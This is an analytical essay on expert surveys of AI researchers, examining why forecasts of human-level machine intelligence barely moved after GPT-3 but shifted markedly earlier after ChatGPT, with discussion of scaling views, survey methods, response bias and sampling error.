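Many probably did, but few seem to have thought that larger models of the same kind would be enough to reach it. In mid-2022, 57% of the language researchers in one survey agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field.

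The best-supported explanation for why researchers kept their HLMI dates is that they believed new ideas were still missing. The next best is that they already expected rapid progress. There is less evidence that they dismissed GPT-3 as engineering outside their own subfields, and even less that they thought robotics was lagging behind.

### Bigger models without new ideas

Both percentages come from the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, around the time the ESPAI opened. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Their average guess was that 47% would think scaling was enough, which was further from the real figure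 than any other average guess in the survey.

The statement about scaling covered only language, and it allowed for any amount of computing power and data that could exist this century. People who rejected it could hardly have expected scaling alone to produce HLMI, which includes every other kind of work. But people who thought scaling would solve all but one or two of the important problems also had to reject it. Half the respondents thought some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. 72% said the field focused too much on scale.

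Michael and colleagues surveyed a different group of researchers from the ESPAI. They analysed replies from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. They recruited openly, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans were heavily overrepresented. The ESPAI team emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, which also cover vision, robotics and mathematical theory. The language researchers presumably knew GPT-3 better than most of the researchers the ESPAI team emailed. They may also have had more reason to resist the idea that a bigger network could replace their knowledge of language.

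For *Interviews*, Vael Gates spoke to a group closer to the ESPAI's population: 97 AI researchers, 92 of them picked at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. In these interviews, held in February and March 2022, Gates described GPT-3's abilities and asked whether continued investment and technical progress would ever lead to AI that could replace all current human jobs. Three quarters said at some point that it would. Among those who thought it would never happen, the most common reason was that they could not see it coming from current progress. One person categorized most of the answers, so the proportions are approximate.

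Some of the field's best-known researchers said much the same in public. In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), he was responding to tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm co-founded by two of his former colleagues. Nabla found that GPT-3 could help with simple administrative work but lacked the memory, logic and sense of time that many medical questions required.

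The following year LeCun set out the gaps in more detail in *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), written with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, underlies GPT-3 and most other recent AI. The three wrote that deep-learning systems needed far more examples or trials than people do and coped worse when conditions changed, and that work on tasks requiring a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". The Next Web (2021) reported that they nonetheless expected better network designs to lead eventually to every aspect of human intelligence, including reasoning and common sense. Bengio told Communications of the ACM that scaling up existing networks would probably not be enough. He and Hinton both changed their minds about timing after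 ChatGPT.

The argument became heated a few weeks before the 2022 ESPAI opened. DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single network that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robotic arm. On 14 May, Nando de Freitas, a head of research at DeepMind, said on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that everything now depended on scale. LeCun replied three days later, as The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports, that scaling was necessary but several basic concepts were missing, such as how machines could learn about the world by watching it, as babies do. He thought nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take, because nobody knew how many concepts were missing. The two men disagreed less than it seemed, since de Freitas's list of things to scale included "smarter memory" and "INNOVATIVE DATA", which LeCun might well have counted as new ideas.

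Someone who held LeCun's view could be impressed by GPT-3 and still change their HLMI date very little. Suppose HLMI requires both enough scale and some missing ideas, and a forecaster treats the two as independent. Before GPT-3, this person gives a 90% chance that scale will be sufficient by 2060 and a 56% chance that someone will have found the ideas by then, so the chance of HLMI is about 50%. If GPT-3 removes all doubt about scale, the chance of HLMI by 2060 rises only to 56%. The surveys' averaged curve climbs by about one percentage point a year near its middle, so the 50% date would move five or six years earlier, a shift small enough to have gone undetected in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A forecaster who had seriously doubted that scale would be sufficient would have to move their date further.

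This makes it plausible that forecasts stayed stable because researchers thought important ideas were still missing. But Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers only once, so their survey can't show whether support for scaling had changed. If it had risen from, say, 5% in 2019 to the 17% they found, some researchers would have changed their minds, and their forecasts should have moved.

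### How much credit did researchers give computing power?

The ESPAI respondents seem at first to have had more faith in computing power than the language researchers did. AI Impacts asked them to estimate how much of the progress in AI capabilities would have been lost if the past decade had gone differently.

| Input | Imagined change | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
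| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge and share datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 30% | 25% |

People who credited cheaper hardware with most of the decade's progress arguably should have moved their HLMI dates earlier, because companies were increasing their use of computing much faster than prices were falling. OpenAI had shown that a company could give its models new abilities by spending more on training, without waiting for chips to become cheaper. If prices fall by a factor of 20 in ten years, the same budget buys about 35% more computing each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

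The best reply is that computing power may be necessary but not sufficient. The 2022 median estimates of how much progress would have been lost by cutting hardware, algorithms or data add up to 160%. If their contributions were separate, cutting all three would have removed more progress than there had been. The answers make more sense if the inputs depend on one another, so that cheap chips are of little use without the algorithms and data to exploit them. A researcher could then attribute 60% of past progress to hardware and still expect HLMI to require new ideas.

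The 60% may not even show that respondents thought hardware was especially important. They were asked about computing being four times as expensive by the end of the decade, but about budgets being only halved. If halving a budget loses 35% of progress, as the median respondent thought, halving it twice would leave 0.65 × 0.65 of progress, a loss of 58%, which is almost exactly the answer for hardware. Someone who thought progress depended entirely on the size of the largest training runs should have given a much lower figure than 60%, because with fivefold growth a year, a laboratory that could afford only a quarter of the computation would be about ten months behind.

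The wording may also have raised the hardware answers. In the 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts gave 75% and 20% as sample answers for hardware, but only 20% for data, funding and algorithms. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, so many people answered 0% or 100% that they suspected some had misunderstood the questions.

Later research also casts doubt on how respondents ranked hardware and algorithms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months. Halving that rate for a decade would be like cutting computing power by a factor of about 100, compared with a factor of four in the hardware question. Yet respondents thought the hardware change would have slowed progress more.

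The medians for hardware and data, the two inputs most closely associated with scaling, each rose by ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022, perhaps because researchers had noticed what scaling could do. But the median for funding, which pays for scaling, fell, and only 59 to 71 people answered each question in 2016. The answers are therefore too unreliable to show that respondents contradicted themselves by barely changing their HLMI forecasts.

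### Progress that researchers already expected

A forecast should change when something surprising happens, and rapid progress is not surprising to a person who predicted it. Let H be the event that HLMI arrives by 2060, and suppose that AI progress over the next few years will be either fast or slow. The forecaster's present probability of H is an average over the two cases, so fast progress raises it by

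P(H | fast) − P(H) = P(slow) × [P(H | fast) − P(H | slow)]

Suppose two forecasters both give HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and both think it is 30 percentage points likelier after fast progress than after slow progress. One is 90% confident that progress will be fast, and the other is 50% confident. If progress is fast, the first forecaster's probability rises by 3 points, to 53%, and the second's by 15 points, to 65%. On the surveys' averaged curve, a 3-point rise corresponds to a date about three years earlier, and a 15-point rise to one about 15 years earlier.

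Some researchers already expected fast progress before GPT-3. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed 164 people at ICML and two other AI events in the summer of 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% within five years and 60% within ten. But the same group thought it would take about 50 years, until the late 2060s, for there to be an even chance of AI doing 99% of these tasks.

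The team also showed participants an OpenAI chart in which the computation used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. The combined forecast put the chance of this trend continuing for another ten years above 75%. That would multiply the computation by about 20 billion, which respondents almost certainly had not worked out. Still, people who expected the trend to continue would not have been surprised that OpenAI trained a very large model in 2020.

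Someone could have predicted GPT-3's size without predicting that it would pick up new tasks from a few examples. Researchers also brought their forecast for an AI-written bestseller forward by at least ten years between 2016 and 2022, so they had not foreseen all the progress in language. Some experts in the 2018 survey forecast without much care. About a quarter gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one near-term event, such as the arrival of self-driving cars by a certain date.

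It is hard to tell from the surveys which researchers expected the progress and which paid no attention to it, because neither group changes its dates. They would react differently to a slowdown. In the example, the forecaster who was 90% sure of fast progress would drop from 50% to 23% if it failed to come, while an inattentive one would again change nothing. Survey organisers could also ask for conditional forecasts in advance. If a researcher had said in 2019 that a model with GPT-3's abilities by 2022 would not affect their HLMI date, nobody could later claim from their unchanged date that they had missed the news. It would also help to ask a few factual questions about what current systems can do, which people who follow the field should be able to answer.

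In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, most respondents said progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years. This hints that researchers were paying attention to recent progress, but they answered after ChatGPT's release, and they could have noticed a speed-up without having expected it.

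### Engineering at a few companies

Most researchers could not have built GPT-3, since few universities could pay for such a model. Its design also contained little that was new to specialists. In a short essay, *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio wrote that recent advances had come largely "by brute force", through more computing power, data and engineering. A researcher who took this view might admire GPT-3 but see no connection with their own work on, say, computer vision, and no reason to reconsider their views on HLMI.

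The language researchers did associate scaling with companies. Michael and colleagues found that 74% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, a view much more common among academics (82%) than people in industry (58%). Those who held this view also tended to think there was too much focus on scale, with a correlation of 0.43. Still, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the next decade.

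There is little sign that researchers who worked on language expected general AI soon, as they should have if distance from the subject explained the stable dates. Only 17% of them thought scaling would be enough. In Gates's *Interviews*, none of the language researchers expected general AI in less than 50 years, although there were too few of them to settle the question.

A harsher version of this explanation is that experts had professional reasons to play down scaling. In the essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, gwern accused sceptical experts of caring mainly about the status quo and their own respectability. On this view, they would have said the same things in public whether or not scaling worked. The NLP survey counts against this. Respondents guessed that nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, but only 17% did. If researchers had been hiding a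 belief in scaling to fit in, support in the survey would probably have been higher than they guessed.

### Language and physical work

Respondents do not seem to have seen physical work as the hardest part of HLMI. The 2016 medians that AI Impacts published for four occupations show this, in both the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms of the question. If they had, GPT-3 would have given them good reason not to revise their HLMI dates, because a model that only writes does none of the physical work that HLMI requires.

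| Occupation | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |

Surgery demands fine control of the hands, yet respondents expected machines to master it 20 years before they mastered AI research. The pattern was similar in 2023. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away, and the only physical one was wiring a house. Respondents expected machines to do that two years before they could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper.

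By 2022, researchers also had some reason to think that progress in language would carry over to robots. DeepMind's Gato, which could control a robotic arm, was a transformer like GPT-3. Its largest version had only 1.18 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and clearly outperformed the smaller ones. Researchers could reasonably have doubted that this would soon lead to a robot electrician, and their forecast for when machines would fold laundry did move later between 2016 and 2019. But slow progress in robotics could have held the HLMI date in place only if respondents had physical work in mind when they chose it, and Grace and colleagues think many may not have.

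## Could the stability come from how people answer surveys?

The way people answer surveys could explain only part of the stability. The questions were worded in years from now, so if people had given the same answers in 2022 as in 2016 out of habit, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence would have moved six years later, to 2067. Respondents in 2022 instead put it at 2060. Chance is harder to rule out, because the samples were small enough that the surveys could have missed a real shift of several years.

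| Explanation | Date it predicts for 2022 | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents had not thought about the question and repeated a familiar answer | About 2067 | Fails alone, but could have diluted a real shift |
| People always place AI the same distance ahead | 2067 | Refuted |
| People place AI near the end of their own career or life | About 2067, for a new sample of similar age | Refuted |
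| Respondents remembered the published date | About 2060 | Unlikely |
| The mix of researchers changed | Earlier or later, depending on the mix | Could account for a few years |
| Researchers who had changed their minds did not reply | About 2060 | Possible, but without direct evidence |
| Chance | Any date within about six years of the one expected | Could hide a moderate shift |

### Inattention

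In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI, or something similar, would be developed. 6% answered "very little", 27% "a little", 28% "a moderate amount", 31% "a lot" and 8% "a great deal". A third of the sample had therefore thought little about the question before estimating three points on a probability curve in a short survey.

People without a settled view might say "40 years" whenever anyone asks. This would make the calendar date later in each survey, so inattention alone can't explain a flat date. But it could dilute a change of mind among those who were paying attention. Suppose that in 2016 everyone had the same exponential curve, reaching 50% after 45 years, and that by 2022 a share f of them had halved that wait while the rest repeated their old answer. The averaged curve then reaches 50% after t years, where

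(1 − f) × 2^(−t/45) + f × 2^(−t/22.5) = 1/2

| Share who halve their wait | Group's 50% date in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2067 |
| 23% | 2060 |
| 39% (as many as had thought "a lot" or "a great deal") | 2056 |
| 67% (as many as had given it at least moderate thought) | 2050 |
| Everybody | About 2045 |

The survey's 50% date of 2060 is what we would expect if about one researcher in four had halved their estimate of the wait and nobody else had reconsidered, or if everyone had shortened their estimate slightly. We can't tell which happened from that date alone. But the date would have moved noticeably if most of the people who had given the question at least moderate thought had halved their estimates.

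AI Impacts' report on the 2022 survey did not include respondents' answers about how much they had previously thought about the question. Grace and colleagues report that 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, almost the same share as in 2016. The forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, so it can change a lot without any growth in the small group who have thought about the question closely.

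It would help to know whether respondents who had thought more about the subject gave different dates, but the papers on the 2016 and 2023 surveys do not make this comparison. The closest evidence is from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues estimated that respondents more familiar with AI safety gave slightly later dates, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

The 2023 paper compares people who had thought more and less about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but only on how good or bad they expected HLMI to be. Those results are hard to use because two of them can't both be true of the same group. In one comparison, 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. In another, the median chance given by those who had thought more was only 5%.

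Few respondents seem to have been clearly confused by the questions. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave lower probabilities for later years, and the organisers removed those answers. Some respondents wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years, and the organisers converted those answers.

### Round numbers and familiar distances

Survey respondents often give round numbers. The median estimates of the wait for HLMI in 2016 were 15, 40 and 100 years, and a commenter on Grace's announcement of the 2022 results noted that many of the percentages ended in 0 or 5. Rounding can hide one person's change of mind, since someone whose real estimate falls from 42 years to 38 may say "40" both times.

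In a large group, these errors mostly cancel out. Suppose everyone rounds to the nearest ten and everyone's real estimate falls by four years. If the estimates are evenly spread, about 40% of people lower their answer by ten years and the rest don't change theirs, so the average answer also falls by four years. A median can stick at a popular number such as 40, but this is less of a problem for the 2016 and 2022 dates because the ESPAI team averaged the respondents' curves.

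A more serious suspicion is that forecasters always predict AI the same comfortable number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. They called this weak evidence of a preference for that range. They also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions.

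Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. They took it to show whether an expert had made each prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Several people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

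| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The "other AI researchers" are the group most like the survey respondents, and they were almost as likely to predict a date more than 75 years away as one in the range people supposedly favour. These percentages come from small samples. The predictions also came from people who chose to publish them, whereas the survey respondents might never have offered a date without being asked.

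The survey dates are better evidence. The predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The seven-year drop by 2022 would not settle the question alone, because it is barely more than the margin of error, but the 2023 figure does.

Some respondents in 2022 may have repeated the widely reported 2016 forecast of "about 2060", but probably too few to explain why the forecast barely moved. According to Grace's announcement, respondents asked for a number of years gave a combined date 29 years away (2051), while those asked for probabilities gave one 46 years away (2068). If many people had been repeating a published date, the two groups' dates should have been much closer together.

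Respondents do not seem to know what their colleagues think either. In the 2023 survey, only 10% believed they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, although their forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007 that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive. He named this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. Nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*. A looser version, often applied to AI researchers, is that they predict AI will arrive just after they retire, when nobody can hold them to the forecast.

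Respondents to the 2016 survey had started their doctorates 8.6 years earlier on average. If they began at about 24, they were about 33 when they answered and would be about 78 in 2061. That fits the law, but an average can match a human lifespan by accident. If the law were true, older researchers would expect a shorter wait than younger ones, by about one year for every year of age.

The surveys didn't ask for people's ages, so the available tests use experience instead. A commenter, aog, plotted the 2022 data and found almost no correlation between years in the field and HLMI dates. The slight trend was contrary to the law, with more experienced researchers forecasting longer waits. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of seniority in 2016 or of time in the field in 2023. In 2019, researchers who had graduated longer ago forecast slightly shorter waits, but the difference was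 not significant.

Studies of published predictions also found little sign that forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death had been spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would have fallen that close. In a later version of the same dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. AI Impacts suggested that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for technologies that could prevent the forecaster's death, such as copying a mind into a computer.

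Even if the Maes-Garreau law were true, it would not explain why the surveys' date stayed nearly the same. Each survey sampled new authors, who were probably about as far from retirement as those before them, so under the law the date should have moved later as time passed. It should have stayed the same only if the same people were asked again, but the 2019 panel, which did ask the same people, moved its date 14 years later.

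### New authors and regional differences

The 2016 and 2022 surveys mostly reached different people. Judging by how many authors the organisers contacted, the number publishing at the surveyed conferences grew about fivefold between 2015 and 2021, so at most about one in five of the 2021 authors could have published there in 2015. Most 2022 respondents therefore had no earlier answer to revise, and the stable forecast doesn't show that individual researchers refused to change their minds.

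This matters if newcomers hold different views. Forecasts varied little with respondents' experience but a lot with where they had studied. In 2016, the combined forecast put HLMI 30 years away for respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who had taken it in North America. Forecasts for the two countries with the most respondents were similarly far apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The two regions hardly differed on nearer events, with respondents from both expecting machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 11 years.

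Later surveys found smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues reported that in 2019, researchers who had studied in Asia expected a 49% shorter wait for HLMI than those who had studied in North America. The team had again read a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. The correct figure is about 38%, and the difference would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group.

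In the 2016 sample, 31% of respondents had studied in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. AI Impacts did not publish this breakdown for 2022, so readers can't tell from its report whether a change in the sample affected the forecast date, though it is possible to estimate how large a change that would have required.

If we fit simple exponential curves to the 2016 regional dates, respondents who had studied in Asia would give HLMI a 65% chance of arriving within 45 years, and those who had studied in North America would give it a 34% chance. If ten of every hundred respondents were people who had studied in North America rather than Asia, the average would fall by three percentage points and the 50% date would be three or four years later. The regional gap was smaller in 2023, so the same change would move the date by only about a year.

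A change in who responded could have hidden a real shift of ten years towards earlier dates only if respondents who had studied in North America had replaced nearly all those who had studied in Asia, which is very unlikely. If the share from Asia rose instead, that change would have made the overall forecast earlier, and the flat result would hide a move towards later dates among researchers from the same region.

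Only 14% of the people who answered the 2019 panel survey had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This regional imbalance may explain why the panel's date was already late in 2016, but it can't explain why the same people gave an even later date in 2019.

### The people who did not reply

Most of the invited researchers did not reply, so on three occasions the organisers compared respondents with non-respondents, using public information such as academic websites.

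| Survey | How respondents differed from non-respondents |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528 on average), less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1), fewer women (5% against 10%); no significant difference by region |
| 2019 | Lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it; more likely to work in universities |
| 2023 | Less likely than average to reply: people in industry (61% of the average rate), women (66%), people with at least 1,000 citations (69%), people in Asia (84%) |

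Grace and colleagues called the 2016 differences small, though the difference in citations seems larger than that. But neither citations nor seniority predicted HLMI dates in that survey, so correcting for them would hardly change the result. The missing industry researchers could matter more, because companies built the large language models. In 2019, academics predicted a wait about 19% longer than other researchers did, but the difference was not significant. Even if the difference was real, raising industry's share of the sample by ten percentage points would shorten the combined wait by less than a year.

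These comparisons can't show whether people with particular opinions were more likely to reply. In the comments on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), one critic asked whether the 17% response rate meant that researchers worried about AI were more likely to finish the survey. Another raised the same concern about logos as Anderljung. Grace replied that the invitation was vague and that the 2016 check had found no great demographic differences. The team had also usually offered $50, hoping that money would be a stronger motive than the wish to express an opinion. Grace conceded that this probably hadn't worked as intended, because the payment made little difference to the response rate.

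Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a related complaint about the organisers' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into preventing human extinction. Grace told the magazine that this complaint was "probably hard to head off", and pointed out that she had written against the case for expecting AI to cause extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers defended the 2023 ESPAI's 15% response rate by noting that another large survey of AI researchers had reached only 4%.

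The critics focused mainly on forecasts of catastrophe. If the surveys did attract people worried about AI, and such people tend to expect HLMI sooner, then the published HLMI dates are too early. But a constant bias cannot hide a trend, and a bias that grew between 2016 and 2022 would have moved the date earlier. The bias would produce false stability only if researchers who came to expect HLMI sooner because of GPT-3 also became less willing to reply.

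Suppose half of all researchers in 2022 gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2060 and the other half gave it 25%. If everyone had answered the survey, the average would be 50%. If the first group were only half as likely to reply, the average would be 42%, and the estimated 50% date would be about eight years too late. A new imbalance of that size could hide a substantial shift in researchers' views. There is no direct evidence of such an imbalance, which would be about as strong as the largest demographic difference in the 2023 check.

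### How large a shift could chance have hidden?

The published confidence bands show the uncertainty in the probabilities but give no margin in years. The earlier rough calculation, based on the spread of individual answers, put the standard error of the change between 2016 and 2022 at about three years. The 2023 paper can be used to check that estimate.

Grace and colleagues tested how far the answers about a 50% chance of HLMI had moved between 2022 and 2023. Leaving out extreme answers, the average wait fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The margin of error was therefore about 4.9 years. For two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ whose answers have a similar spread s, the standard error of the difference is

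SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The test apparently covered only the half of each sample that had the fixed-probabilities form, about 230 people in 2022 and 857 in 2023. This implies a spread of about 34 years. With the same spread, the margin for 2016 and 2022 is about seven years for that half of the samples and about five years for the full samples of 259 and 461 people. The earlier estimate of six years falls between the two.

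With a margin of error of six years, an observed move of one year earlier is compatible with a real move anywhere from seven years earlier to five years later. A real shift of five years would have had less than a 40% chance of showing up as statistically significant. An 80% chance would require a shift of about 2.8 standard errors, or a little over eight years.

The same uncertainty weakens the argument that researchers did become more optimistic. The 2022 date was only five to seven years earlier than it would have been if their beliefs had not changed, and that difference is close to the margin of error.

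The 2019 panel was much less sensitive. If we treat its shuffling result (p ≈ 0.10) as an ordinary significance test, the 14-year shift has a standard error of about 8.5 years, so the real change could be anywhere from three years earlier to 31 years later. The panel could easily have missed a 20-year shift.

Even if all 352 people from the 2016 survey had answered again, the standard error would have fallen only to about three years, and the panel would still have been unlikely to detect a five-year shift.

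## What does the earlier date given after ChatGPT show?

It shows that researchers' forecasts could change a lot without a change in the question. In October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This counts against several explanations for the earlier stability, including the demanding definition of HLMI and slow progress in robotics. It is much harder to tell which of that year's events changed researchers' minds.

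### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues ran the third ESPAI survey from 5 to 24 October 2023. They added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to the original two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and this time they wrote to every author whose address they could find. They also registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

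| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Responses to the HLMI question | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% date for HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date, fixed probabilities only | 2051 | 2040 |
| 50% date, fixed years only | 2068 | 2057 |

The FAOL date also moved earlier, by 48 years. The team tested both changes on the half of respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form, using a method that leaves out extreme answers. Chance is very unlikely to explain either change (p = .0001 for HLMI and .0052 for FAOL).

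### Is the drop real?

The new venues in the 2023 survey can't explain the earlier date. Grace and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML authors with the other respondents, and the two groups' HLMI dates differed by only a quarter of a year. Adding the other respondents therefore moved the combined date by a few weeks at most.

The wording of the HLMI question did not change, and the forecast wait fell by twelve years on both of its forms, from 46 years to 34 on the fixed-years form and from 29 to 17 on the fixed-probabilities form. The organisers changed the order of some questions in 2023, but the new order would have had to affect both forms equally to produce this pattern.

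Payment may also have differed between the surveys. In 2023 the team offered $50 to one test group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team had also usually offered $50 in 2022, so most respondents probably had a similar incentive in both years. The overall response rate fell slightly, so payment is unlikely to have brought in a large new group with different opinions.

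A larger share of respondents finished the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). This matters little for the HLMI question, because about 62% of respondents answered it in each year.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, but it makes it less clear how much of the change since 2016 came before the 2022 survey. If answers in 2022 were as spread out as the earlier calculation suggested, that year's date has a margin of error of about three years. Researchers' true average in 2022 could have been 2057, in which case the date moved four years earlier before ChatGPT and ten years earlier afterwards. The total change of 14 years is much more certain than this split.

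The date for a 10% chance of HLMI also moved earlier. In the 2022 survey, the wait was about seven years for a 10% chance and 38 years for a 50% chance. In the 2023 survey, the waits were about four and 24 years. Both shrank by roughly two fifths, which would happen if most respondents had shortened their forecasts by a similar proportion. If only a few enthusiasts had switched to very early dates, the wait for a 10% chance would have shrunk proportionally more than the wait for a 50% chance.

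### HLMI moved, but the milestones hardly did

Before ChatGPT, researchers had moved their forecasts for some distant milestones decades earlier without changing their HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023 the pattern reversed. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. They give a standard error of 0.18 years, but the published standard deviation of 2.0 implies about 0.35. Even with the larger error, the average shift is more than chance would normally produce.

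The milestones moved fewer years than HLMI partly because they were closer to begin with. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, and a task that is eight years away can't move thirteen years earlier, as HLMI did. If the task's date moves one year earlier while another year passes, the wait falls from eight years to six, or by a quarter. The wait for HLMI fell by more than a third. The milestones therefore also moved less than HLMI in proportion, but the difference is smaller than it is in years.

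Forecasts also moved to earlier dates for just a few tasks. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 milestones and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The later dates don't all reflect greater pessimism, because a task that researchers in 2016 expected within five years would almost inevitably get a later date in 2023 unless a machine had already done it.

Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023 on the fixed-probabilities form. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results among 32, though none of the seven would pass a strict correction for so many tests. Five of the seven tasks involve language, such as transcribing speech and answering questions that have no settled answer. A person who had just used ChatGPT would be most likely to reconsider their forecasts for these five.

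Forecasts for occupations changed more. The table shows how far the average wait for a 50% chance fell when the question took the same form and extreme answers were excluded.

| Occupation | Fall in the wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
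| The respondent's own choice of a very late occupation | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |

Respondents had expected AI research to be automated much later than truck driving, so that forecast could move earlier by more years. The change is still striking because they were forecasting the automation of their own job.

In 2023, researchers may have been bringing their HLMI forecast into line with changes they had already made to other forecasts. In 2022 they probably expected machines to prove publishable theorems by about 2045, some 15 years before HLMI. In 2023 the theorem date was still 2045, but the HLMI date had moved to within two years of it. Researchers no longer seemed to expect a long wait between machines doing the hardest tasks on the list and doing everything else. A forecaster who had thought this through in 2022 could have given an earlier HLMI date before seeing ChatGPT.

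### What the drop does to the earlier explanations

The forecast date moved much earlier in 2023 even though the definition of HLMI was just as demanding as before, so the definition can't have been what kept the date near 2060. It might still have weakened the effect of GPT-3 on forecasts, if researchers saw little connection between writing prose and doing every human job. But ChatGPT also only wrote text, and forecasts changed a lot after its release.

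In 2023, respondents brought HLMI forward by thirteen years without any comparable change in most of their forecasts for physical work. Their forecasts for folding laundry and assembling LEGO barely changed, and their date for automating truck driving did not move, so researchers were not simply waiting for better robots before they moved the HLMI date.

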